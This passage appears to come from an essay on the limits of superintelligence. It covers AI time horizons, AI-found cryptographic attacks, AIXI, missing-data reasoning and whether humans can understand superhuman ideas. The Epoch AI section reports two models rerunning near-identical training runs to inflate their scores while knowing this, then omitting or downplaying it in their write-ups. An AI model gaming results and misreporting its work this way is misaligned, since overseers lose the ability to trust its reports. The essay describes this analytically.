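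The results show that a good deliberator has to know when to stop. They don't show that long reasoning usually does harm, because the researchers chose tasks they expected to cause trouble, and the models are now more than a year old. The minister's first estimate of inflation may be better than the one she reaches hours later, after thinking of more things that might affect it.

### How long a task AI agents can complete

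METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, the task length at which METR expects an AI agent to succeed half the time. METR sets each task's length by timing skilled people on it, and most of the tasks are in software. A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 METR paper, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. It attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, as we would expect given that the chance of an uncorrected error grows with the number of steps.

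In May 2026, about a year after measuring o3, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. Sixteen hours is just over three doublings from o3's 110 minutes, so if the new model had reached 16 hours, the horizon had been doubling about every four months. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it scored the attempts.

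METR added much longer tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker when a task required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

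The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Equal proportional increases in the horizon also don't always mean equal progress. Fithian found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

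Horizons are far shorter in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures from inside AI companies. For tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas much of a researcher's work depends on earlier conversations and what colleagues want.

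In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that its agents could do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, the company reported that agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Both can be true, since an agent may finish some tasks that take days and fail at many that take a few hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs trained models. How hard a task is for an AI system evidently depends on much more than how long it takes a person.

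### Sixty hours on HAWK

Two research projects from 2026 show how differently long deliberation can turn out. The first concerns HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving who sent a message) designed to stay secure even against quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in it in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

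HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's until Claude did. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended.

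Several copies of Claude worked on the problem. They read the published research, reasoned about the mathematics and ran computer experiments. The one researcher involved was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on organisation, such as how to keep track of ideas. The copies nearly missed the discovery when one of the two investigating the key idea rejected it as unworkable. The other found a way to use it, and after exchanging more messages they agreed that the attack worked.

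### Reinventing a training method

In October, Epoch AI reported much less success when it asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a language model. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for its experiments and no internet access.

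On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement that SDPO brings. But it made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for that. Sol also seems to have copied the useful part from methods it had already learned. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

When the two models stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Training involves some randomness, so the best of many runs will look good even if the method is useless. If chance typically moves a score by one point, the best of 20 identical runs will be almost two points above the average. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all.

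Newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper still didn't match its results, so finding the idea wasn't the only difficulty. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial version of SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments went badly.

### What separates the two projects

The most obvious difference is that the models could check their progress more cheaply on HAWK than on the training method. Anyone can test an attack on HAWK by generating a key and seeing whether the attack recovers it. For the smallest version, this takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026), and gives a clear yes or no. Testing a training method takes repeated training runs, and each result depends partly on chance. If chance typically moves a score by one point, reliably detecting a one-point improvement takes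 about eight runs with the new method and eight without it, and detecting a half-point improvement takes about 32 of each. A model working on the training method therefore gets fewer and less reliable corrections for the same money.

Other results fit this explanation. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors then graded the work. The agents needed no help with the engineering, where a broken program is usually obvious at once, but they made no substantial progress on the research questions. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

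But deliberation can succeed without an easy test of the final result. In a second project, Claude Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Nobody can run this attack, because it requires encrypting 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. Claude found it in about a week, and two researchers at Anthropic then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Claude could still check the central idea along the way with mathematical arguments and small experiments. These checks probably explain why it succeeded without a final test, since early checks save far more work than late ones.

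The AES project also shows how a system can deliberate for longer than its context window allows. Claude wrote about a billion tokens, a thousand times what a million-token window can hold. The session that produced the main idea began by reviewing what earlier agents had found and ended with a report, which later agents used to develop the rest. People also hand work to each other this way, but these agents all had the same training and could read a report in moments.

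Persistence mattered in all three projects. At first Claude wouldn't work seriously on AES because it considered the cipher too well studied to improve on. The researcher had to tell it several times to look for something difficult and worth publishing. One copy gave up on the right idea for HAWK, and Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO, which it had good reason to think would work. Even a thinker that never tires can stop too early, because deciding whether to work on an idea for another week depends partly on foresight. In these projects, a person or a second copy of the model supplied the foresight that the first copy lacked.

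However, the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. The projects used different models, and the HAWK agents had a larger budget, published research to read and a person to keep them organised. The reporting also differed, since Epoch AI chose its problem in advance and would have reported any result, while Anthropic described the attacks that worked. In July, METR (2026) warned that reports of what AI contributes to AI research generally favour successes. The human side of Epoch AI's comparison was selected for success too, since SDPO became the standard because it worked. Nobody has counted the researchers who spent the same months trying to improve training and found nothing.

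## The ideal reasoner, and what thinking cannot supply

An AI system that fails to invent a better training method may have thought too little or reasoned badly, or its experiments may have provided too little information. One way to separate these causes is to ask what an agent that could think without limit would still get wrong. Hutter (2003) described such an agent, AIXI, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Nobody can build AIXI, but it ranks highest on a scale of intelligence that Hutter devised with Shane Legg.

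### A score for every possible agent

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. At each step in their framework, an agent acts and the environment responds with an observation and a reward, a number that is higher when things are going better. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees them land, and wins a dollar if it was right. With fair coins it should always guess one, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

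An agent's score adds up its results in every environment, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which never exceeds 1. The sum covers every environment whose behaviour a computer program could in principle calculate, even if chance plays a part. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string usually needs a program about as long as itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment counts for about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one.

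The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. When asked how 2, 4, 6, 8 continues, people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but its fifth value is 58. The formula fits the four numbers, and we reject it because it is more complicated.

Suppose there were only three environments, taking 3, 5 and 10 bits to describe and so having weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that gets the full reward in the third and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. A simple learner that gets half the reward in the first two and nothing in the third scores 0.078, eighty times as much. The measure therefore favours generality, which is why a chess computer does very badly on it.

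The formula has no explicit term for memory or planning, but Legg and Hutter use a series of simple agents to illustrate why both raise the score. The first agent keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. It fails in an environment that gives a reward only when an action differs from the previous one, because it doesn't relate one action to the next. An agent whose table also covers its last two actions succeeds. Both agents do badly at a playground slide, where resting at the bottom brings a small reward immediately, while climbing brings nothing until the agent slides down on the next turn. Over two turns, climbing brings more than five times as much reward as resting, but only an agent that adds up the next two rewards will choose to climb. No fixed horizon is long enough for every environment. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses,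 for example, but not for chess.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. We also don't know how well people would do. Legg and Hutter note that much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and wonder whether some learning programs might score about as well as people. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter doubts that humans are already close to the maximum but can't rule it out.

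### How AIXI decides

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. Before each action, it chooses the policy p that maximises

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(p, q)

A policy is a plan that specifies a response to everything the agent might observe. Each q is a program that might be generating the agent's world. The sum includes only programs that would have produced exactly what the agent has seen, given its actions. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and shorter programs again count for more. R(p, q) is the reward the policy would collect between now and the agent's last step if q were generating its world. AIXI takes the first action of the best policy, observes the result, drops every program that predicted something else, and repeats the calculation.

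Suppose only two programs still fit the past, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI gives the first world an 80% chance and the second 20%. One policy earns a reward of 5 in the first world and nothing in the second, an average of 4. Another earns 3 in the first and 10 in the second, an average of 4.4. A third gives up 1 to run a test that reveals which world is real, then earns 5 or 10, for an average of 5 after subtracting the test. AIXI therefore runs the test, even though it has no built-in curiosity. Genewein and colleagues add that it stops exploring once further knowledge would no longer raise its expected reward.

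AIXI is the best agent on average, but other agents will beat it in particular worlds. Someone also has to supply its rewards and decide how much weight to give the distant future relative to the near future. Genewein and colleagues say no single weighting is right.

### Three limits removed at once

AIXI has none of the human limits on foresight, working memory or deliberation. It plans to its last step, considering every action it could take and every observation that could follow. It weighs every program that fits everything it has observed in one sum, so it would never lose track of one consideration while thinking about another. And it never has to act before it has finished calculating.

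AIXI's foresight, memory and deliberation all follow from maximising one sum, rather than being separate parts. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter sees no reason why ideal intelligence shouldn't have a simple description from which most of its traits emerge.

A limited mind has to divide its resources between considering more hypotheses and looking further ahead. Take an agent with two possible actions and two possible observations at each step. Each step can go four ways, so the next 20 steps can go about a trillion ways. If the agent also considers a thousand hypotheses about the world, it has about a million billion cases to evaluate. For the same amount of work, it could consider a single hypothesis and look 25 steps ahead.

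In this example, giving up 999 hypotheses allows only five more steps of planning. That is usually a bad trade-off, since the one remaining hypothesis may be wrong, and a longer plan based on a poor model can be worse than a short one. A machine with more computing power might therefore do better to consider more possibilities than to plan further ahead, at least until its model of the world is good.

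### A version with limits

AIXI can't exist because its calculation never ends. Weighing a program requires working out what it would output, and some programs run forever without producing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can identify all of them. A computer could get closer and closer to AIXI's answer, but in general there would be no way to tell how close it was.

Hutter therefore designed a version called AIXItl, in which *t* is a limit on time and *l* a limit on length. It considers every decision-making program of at most *l* bits and runs each one for at most *t* steps per decision. Each program proposes an action and estimates the future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. A program could get its action chosen by overestimating the reward, so AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs that provably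 never overestimate.

By this standard, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the same limits that comes with such a proof. It takes about *t* × 2ˡ steps for each decision, in addition to the search for proofs, which takes even longer. If *l* is 100 bits, about 12 letters of text, there are about 10³⁰ programs. A computer that ran a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years for one decision, and each extra letter would make that 256 times longer.

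Hutter compares the procedure to a person who thinks of several options, estimates the consequences of each and picks the best. He considers it worse than human thinking only in the time it takes. But AIXItl follows one program at a time instead of combining the knowledge in several. If one program models exporters well and another models banks well, AIXItl will follow one or the other, unless a single program within the length limit models both. It also excludes programs that make excellent decisions but can't prove anything about their results, and most human experts can't either.

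### An agent outside its own world

AIXI considers only worlds that a program could compute. Because no program can compute AIXI, the agent can't appear in any of them. It plans its future actions, but it can't represent the machine that produces them as something that might break or be altered.

Hutter describes a related problem for any robot that starts without knowledge. The robot works perfectly until its battery is nearly flat, and then stops for good, so it can't learn from experience that it has to recharge. Hutter concludes that such robots need some built-in abilities to survive, as animals do.

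AIXI also can't represent a second AIXI. This matters because other people often plan too. The currency traders whose actions the finance minister is predicting are also predicting hers. Genewein and colleagues report that Meulemans and colleagues (2025) have extended the theory to an agent that is part of its own world and can reason about other agents as capable as itself. The original model is useful for understanding the limits of one mind facing a simpler world, but less so for understanding competition among several superintelligences.

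### What brute force hides

Inventing concepts and thinking of good questions are two of the hardest parts of science, and AIXI doesn't have to do either. Physicists needed the concept of velocity before they could work out force, but AIXI's infinite list of programs already includes those that use velocity, as well as those that use concepts nobody has thought of. Instead of thinking of good questions, AIXI calculates the value of every experiment it could run.

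Real systems have to search for these entries, and the search is practical only if they make assumptions about where to look. Genewein and colleagues point out that such assumptions save work but also limit what a system can ever find. An astronomer who assumes that all orbits are circles will fit the data sooner than one who considers every curve, but will never discover that the planets move in ellipses. More computing doesn't remove that limit. The AI models that tried to invent a training method had plenty of computing for experiments, but used some of it to run nearly identical ones.

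Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the paper, suspects that current AI systems face an "abstraction barrier". Because they learn from human writing, they may be able to recombine human concepts but not form new ones. The paper describes a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. According to the paper, this model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

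They are probably right, but a human scholar locked in the same library wouldn't arrive at relativity either. Physicists did so partly because of experiments on electricity and light that nobody had done in Newton's time. The example is therefore better evidence that new concepts require new observations than that machines can't form concepts.

Lerchner also makes a stronger claim, that computation can't discover basic concepts without an agent that experiences the world. Hutter's theory suggests otherwise. If an ideal learner receives raw measurements, the shortest programs that predict them will use whatever regularities the measurements contain, whether or not anyone has named them. But the ideal learner finds these programs by considering every possible program, so the theory doesn't establish whether a machine with limited computing power would find them too.

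### Missing data

Even AIXI can lack facts. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Saying yes wins each of the first twelve notes, so any intelligent player will say yes to the thirteenth, and the questioner will then shoot them. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Thinking longer would not help the intelligent player, because nothing in the first twelve rounds hints at the danger.

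*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes a much more common case, in which researchers who compare two treatments can never see how the same patient would have done on both. Studying more patients doesn't help, because every new patient also has one result that nobody observes. The economist Charles Manski has worked on such problems since the 1980s. His method is to work out what the data imply before assuming anything about what is missing.

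Suppose the records of a million patients show that 70% received treatment A, and 40% of those recovered. The other 30% received treatment B, and 60% of those recovered. We want to know what share would recover if everyone received B. The patients who recovered on B make up 18% of the total (0.3 × 0.6). For the 70% who received A, the records don't show what would have happened on B. None of them might have recovered, or all of them, so the answer lies between 18% and 88%. The same calculation for treatment A gives a range from 28% to 58%.

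| What we assume | Recovery if everyone gets A | Recovery if everyone gets B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28–58% | 18–88% |
| The two groups were alike | 40% | 60% |
| Doctors gave B to milder cases | 49% | 32% |
| The groups differ by at most 10 points | 37–43% | 53–67% |

If the two groups were alike, B is better. But doctors may have given B to the milder cases. Suppose B would have cured only 20% of the sicker patients who received A, while A would have cured 70% of the milder patients who received B. Then A is better, because it would cure 49% of all the patients and B would cure 32%. Both explanations produce the same million records. With two treatments and no assumptions, the ranges of possible overall cure rates always overlap, so records like these can never show by themselves which treatment is better.

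A doctor still has to choose. One reasonable rule is to pick the treatment with the better worst case, which is A, at 28% compared with 18% for B. Another is to minimise the largest possible regret. A could be as much as 60 points worse than B, while B could be at most 40 points worse than A, so a doctor following this rule would pick B. Decision theorists haven't agreed on which rule is right, and calculating faster wouldn't settle the question.

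A weak assumption can help a lot. If we assume that the recovery rates of the two groups, given the same treatment, would differ by at most 10 points, the ranges no longer overlap and B is better. B is better as long as the difference is below 20 points. An intelligent doctor would see that the decision depends on the size of this difference, and would look for evidence about how sick the two groups were. Dominitz and Manski think that intelligence consists largely of judging how much to assume, which means assuming no more than the evidence supports and using everything it does support. They don't count computing power as intelligence, since a calculator isn't more intelligent than the person using it.

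Most of the data can be missing. In an election poll from May 2024, fewer than 1.4% of people responded, and 54.4% of those preferred Donald Trump. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, Trump's support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

### How AIXI would fill the gap

AIXI would compare the two explanations of the medical records by the length of their programs. If one were ten bits longer, AIXI would consider it about a thousand times less likely. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Any general programming language can run programs from another using a translator of fixed length, so the differences are limited, but they could easily exceed ten bits. The choice of language usually hardly matters, because enough evidence overrides the initial probabilities. Here, more records of the same kind would never change the two explanations'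 relative likelihood, so AIXI's confidence could permanently depend on an arbitrary choice of language.

Dominitz and Manski object to Occam's razor for a more basic reason. They know of no serious grounds for believing that simple worlds are more likely than complicated ones. They accept that simplicity can have practical uses, and learning theorists have justified preferring simple models without assuming that the truth is simple. But that justification applies to predictions about new cases similar to those already observed, not to how the patients who received A would have done on B.

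Data from a randomized trial could settle the question. If doctors assigned new patients to A or B at random, the two groups would differ only by chance. AIXI would run such a trial whenever the knowledge was worth the effort. But if a tenth of the patients in each group dropped out, each recovery rate would again be uncertain by up to 10 percentage points.

Some choices can't be tested first. Hutter describes a world in which the first action leads either to full reward forever or to none, and the agent has no way to tell which action leads to which. Any agent that does well in this world would fail in one where the outcomes were swapped. The minister is slightly better off, because other countries have floated their currencies. But those countries differed from hers in many ways, and she can't compare the results of floating her currency and keeping it fixed in the same year.

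Dominitz and Manski conclude that the current kind of AI isn't on the way to handling missing data better than people do. Their evidence is that published machine-learning methods usually fill in missing values as if they resembled the observed ones, and that none of the methods they found works with ranges. This is a fair criticism of the methods but weak evidence about AI systems in general, since a language model can calculate the ranges in the table when asked. A very capable system might also come up with better assumptions, or find records that nobody had thought to use. Dominitz and Manski accept that a future AI might find an approach that people can't yet imagine. But without new data or further assumptions, its ranges would be no narrower than anyone else's.

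### Waiting for the world

Genewein and colleagues include the time it takes to collect new data among the fundamental limits of a superintelligence. Nobody can simulate living organisms or economies precisely enough to replace experiments on them, and chaotic systems such as the weather are no easier to simulate. If a drug takes one year to design and five years to test, a mind that could design it instantly would shorten the project only from six years to five.

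As thinking becomes easier, testing becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a laboratory's researchers come up with ten promising hypotheses a month and can test ten. If an AI system helps them come up with thirty, the backlog grows by twenty a month, and they will learn faster only if they can pick out the better ideas. Genewein and colleagues point out that even purely digital researchers would have to wait for the results of their experiments, however fast they think.

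Better thinking can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose there are 1,024 possible explanations, and each test takes a week. Testing them one by one would take about ten years on average. If each test rules out half of the remaining explanations, finding the right one takes ten weeks. No mind could guarantee an answer sooner with yes-or-no tests done one after another, because nine answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

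Not every problem can be halved in this way. Hutter gives an example that works like a password, where one answer is right and all the wrong answers look the same. Every agent has to try the answers one at a time, so being cleverer doesn't help. A laboratory with enough money could still save time by running many tests at once. Superintelligence will therefore help science most in fields where one clever experiment can rule out many explanations.

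### Physical limits on thinking

Physics also limits thinking itself. Nothing travels faster than light, which would take about 67 milliseconds to travel along the Earth's surface to the opposite side. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, that would be like waiting more than 18 hours. Such a mind could keep the facts it wants to relate close together, or it could spread across the planet and work more like a collective, with each part thinking alone between messages. A very fast mind therefore can't also be very large without losing some of the advantage of being a single mind.

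Energy sets another limit. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, according to a principle the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Today's computers use far more, so the principle leaves room for much more efficient machines, but it rules out brute-force search even among short programs. If AIXItl considered every 200-bit program, each about as long as 25 letters of text, and erased a single bit for each, it would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in nearly 400,000 years. Computers that never erase anything could in theory avoid this limit, but they would still need time to go through all the programs.

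Building things takes time and energy as well. A superintelligence might design a better chip in an afternoon and then have to wait for a factory to make it.

### Hard problems, proved and suspected

Some problems can't be solved in practice even when all the necessary information is available. One common form of encryption publishes the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find the two primes can read the messages. Hutter notes that this would be easy for AIXI, because his theory counts only how much an agent has to observe, not how much it has to calculate. Unlike the doctor, who can't learn which treatment is better by calculating, a real codebreaker could calculate the answer, but not in time.

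Complexity theory studies how much more work problems require as they get larger. Some limits on computation are proved. Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will run forever, and we know that the work needed for perfect play in chess on boards of any size grows exponentially with the board. For many practical problems, such as finding the shortest delivery route through a set of towns, researchers only suspect that no fast method exists. If someone proposes a route shorter than 500 kilometres, we can check it quickly, but finding one may take very long. It is still unknown whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. This is the P versus NP question, and most experts expect the answer to be no.

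Suspected limits may turn out not to exist. Researchers have based many arguments on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the work needed to solve a basic problem in logic grows exponentially with the problem's size. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of it. If the hypothesis is false, those arguments lose their basis, but P versus NP could remain open.

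Disproving a suspected limit may change little in practice. Suppose everyone believed that a problem about a list of *n* numbers takes about n² steps, and someone found a method that takes n^1.9992. If we ignore constant factors, the new method saves about 1% of the work on a list of a million numbers. To halve the work, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

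Proved limits can also matter less than they seem to, because most concern the worst case. They show that any method will be slow on some inputs, but those may not be the inputs people care about. A delivery van with 20 stops has about 60 million billion possible routes, but a well-known method finds the shortest in roughly 400 million steps, which takes an ordinary computer a few seconds at most. In 2006, researchers found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points. When an exact answer would take too long, a route a few per cent longer is usually good enough.

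Genewein and colleagues make the same point about chess. A superintelligence won't be able to play provably perfect chess, but it doesn't need to play perfectly to beat everyone. To show that complexity would hold it back in practice, theorists would have to prove that a problem also has no good approximate solutions on the inputs people actually encounter. Far fewer results establish anything like that. Genewein and colleagues suspect that for many problems, the only way to find out how good a computationally feasible solution can be is to look for one.

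## Whether a superintelligence could think what no human can understand

If a superintelligence found a better method for a hard problem, people could use it without knowing why it works, as they already do with most of their technology. It would be more worrying if nobody could ever understand the method, however much the machine explained it. The physicist David Deutsch argues that this can't happen.

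### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch sets out his reasons in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*:

1. The brain is a universal computer. With enough time and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can run.
2. As far as hardware goes, two minds can therefore differ only in speed and memory.
3. People can extend both. If somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
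4. The rest is software. People can create new explanations, and Deutsch thinks this ability has no built-in limit.
5. So no mind can understand anything that humans couldn't in principle understand too.

When Turing defined computation in 1936, he modelled his machine on a person following rules with pencil and paper. Few computer scientists would dispute that a person with enough paper can therefore run any program, though very slowly.

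Deutsch argues that if some minds had special hardware that others lack, such as a part of the brain for falling in love or for mathematical insight, a person born without that part could add an artificial device that did the same job. The part would only receive signals from the rest of the brain and send signals back, so the device would only have to work out the same signals.

His conclusion is about what a mind could understand, not how long it would take. He accepts that some problems would take us longer than the age of the universe. A machine could therefore far exceed every living person in working memory and deliberation, and probably in foresight, without proving him wrong.

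### Apes and quantum theory

The astronomer Martin Rees thinks there may be aspects of reality that human brains can't grasp but some other intelligence could, just as apes can't understand quantum theory.

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn gave a more exact version of this idea. A mind is *cognitively closed* to something if its ways of forming concepts could never let it understand that thing. McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. We know consciousness by looking inward and the brain by observing it from outside, and McGinn thinks neither method can give us the concept that would connect them. He doesn't think the connection is miraculous, and it might be obvious to a mind built differently.

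Deutsch has compared believing that only superhumans could explain some truths with believing in the supernatural. This is unfair to McGinn, who expects a natural explanation and doubts only that we could find it. Deutsch's better reply is that a superhuman mind's way of forming concepts must itself be a program, and we could run it.

The comparison with apes has the same weakness as Vinge's dog example, since a gap between animals and us doesn't show that there is another between us and a superintelligence. Deutsch also thinks animals differ from us in kind. A wolf can run between trees it has never seen because its genes supply a very sophisticated program, but it can't tell a story about the chase. He thinks apes entirely lack the ability to explain things, which humans have in full.

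That is much less certain than the claim about hardware. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, gives the example of a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping onto the handle. If the cat is being creative in a limited way, human creativity might have limits too. Deutsch answers that the program for jumping onto branches would also work on handles. We can't tell from the cat's behaviour alone which of them is right.

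Deutsch himself guesses that an ape's brain could run a fully human intellect if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. In that sense, apes can "in principle" understand quantum theory, but this doesn't help any actual ape. Rees could accept everything Deutsch says about hardware and reply that humans may be in the same position as the apes.

### Running a program and understanding it

With enough paper, a person could do a language model's calculations by hand. If the model needs a trillion operations for each word and the person does one a second, the first word would take about 32,000 years. Even then, the person might have no idea what the word meant, because each step was only simple arithmetic. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle made a similar point by imagining a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing any Chinese.

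Being able to run every program therefore isn't enough for understanding. Deutsch can answer that the extra hardware should become part of the person's own thinking, like the artificial part that lets someone fall in love. That answer is better, but it changes who does the understanding. If an ape with a rewired brain understood quantum theory, we wouldn't conclude that apes can understand it. A person who could hold four hundred items in mind might be as different from us as that ape would be from other apes.

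People have to rely on chunking. Someone who can relate only about four things at once can combine four facts into one idea, then four such ideas into a larger one. Three levels cover 64 facts, and ten cover about a million. But if an idea depends on forty facts in a way that no grouping preserves, a person could write the facts down and still not see how they fit together. Nobody knows whether there are important ideas like this. Physicists' success with chunking is only weak evidence that there are none, since human physics would be missing any ideas that can't be chunked.

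Time is a more definite limit. A person who mastered ten new concepts every day for 50 years would know about 180,000. If an explanation required a million concepts, nobody would live long enough to understand it, even if each concept were easy.

In a national survey, more than a fifth of Americans couldn't do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asked Deutsch whether these people could come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch thinks they could learn the subject, but might first have to absorb much of the culture around it, including its logic and mathematics. By the same reasoning, people might have to absorb a superintelligence's culture to understand its ideas, and it could add to that culture faster than they learned it.

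The two sides can agree on much about the three abilities. Deutsch grants that a machine could hold more in mind and think for longer, and expects people to make use of those advantages. Rees and McGinn can grant that notes and computers make up for a good deal of missing memory and time, because their concern is which concepts a mind can form, and more foresight, working memory or deliberation might not change that. A superintelligence that exceeded us only in those three abilities could have many thoughts that no unaided person could follow in a lifetime, even if we could in principle understand all of them.

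### What ants could ask of humans

People who can't understand a superintelligence might still hope to tell it what to do. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer tests this hope by imagining that ants had somehow got humans to serve them. He assumes that the humans obey and that nobody's brain changes much, which rules out Deutsch's extra hardware. Seven humans then write memoirs, each under different instructions.

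| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Help with tasks the ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | They never study disease, and colonies die without anyone knowing why |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters near a colony | They farm anteaters so that they can release and kill them |
| Study freely, but act only as before | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
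| Inform the ants, but never act | They can't explain infection to an ant |
| Study freely, and take only actions the ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away, but can't use a fungicide |
| Anything that leaves the ants' way of life unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect ant hills, and no ant gets the chance to live elsewhere |
| What the ants would want if they understood everything | A council argues over theories of this, and sends some ants off at nearly the speed of light |

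Instructions about actions fail because the ants wouldn't recognise the most useful actions. Instructions about results can work better, but if the ants choose the wrong result, they can end up with something like the anteater farms, which they couldn't have foreseen and nobody could explain to them afterwards. The last memoir raises a different difficulty, which is that an ant that understood space travel would be so unlike an ant that there may be no answer to what ants "would want" from it.

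Humans are better off than ants because they can describe results in words and ask questions. A patient who knows no pharmacology can still tell a doctor that she would rather have some pain than be drowsy. A finance minister could tell an AI adviser that small savers must not lose their money, without understanding how it would protect them. But she can only specify results she has a concept of. If the adviser's best option were as strange to her as time dilation is to an ant, she could not ask for it or forbid it.

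Conitzer considers the reply that a superintelligence might not be so far ahead of us, and might understand every subject only about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute to its decisions, with a lot of effort and help. He finds it hard to be confident in this, because it requires that nothing important lies beyond what humans can learn. He also thinks quantum physics may already be near our limit, since physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of it after a century. Yet they teach it to students and build lasers with it, so an idea can be useful to us even if we never find it intuitive.

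### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Researchers can use chess to test whether people can learn from a machine that is better than all of them. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to people.

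AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into long lists of numbers, and one of the lists the researchers studied contains 16,384 numbers. They took pairs of continuations, one that AlphaZero chose and one it rejected, and looked for a small set of weights that scored the chosen continuation higher at every step. They treated each such set as a possible concept. To get difficult positions, they used only those where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

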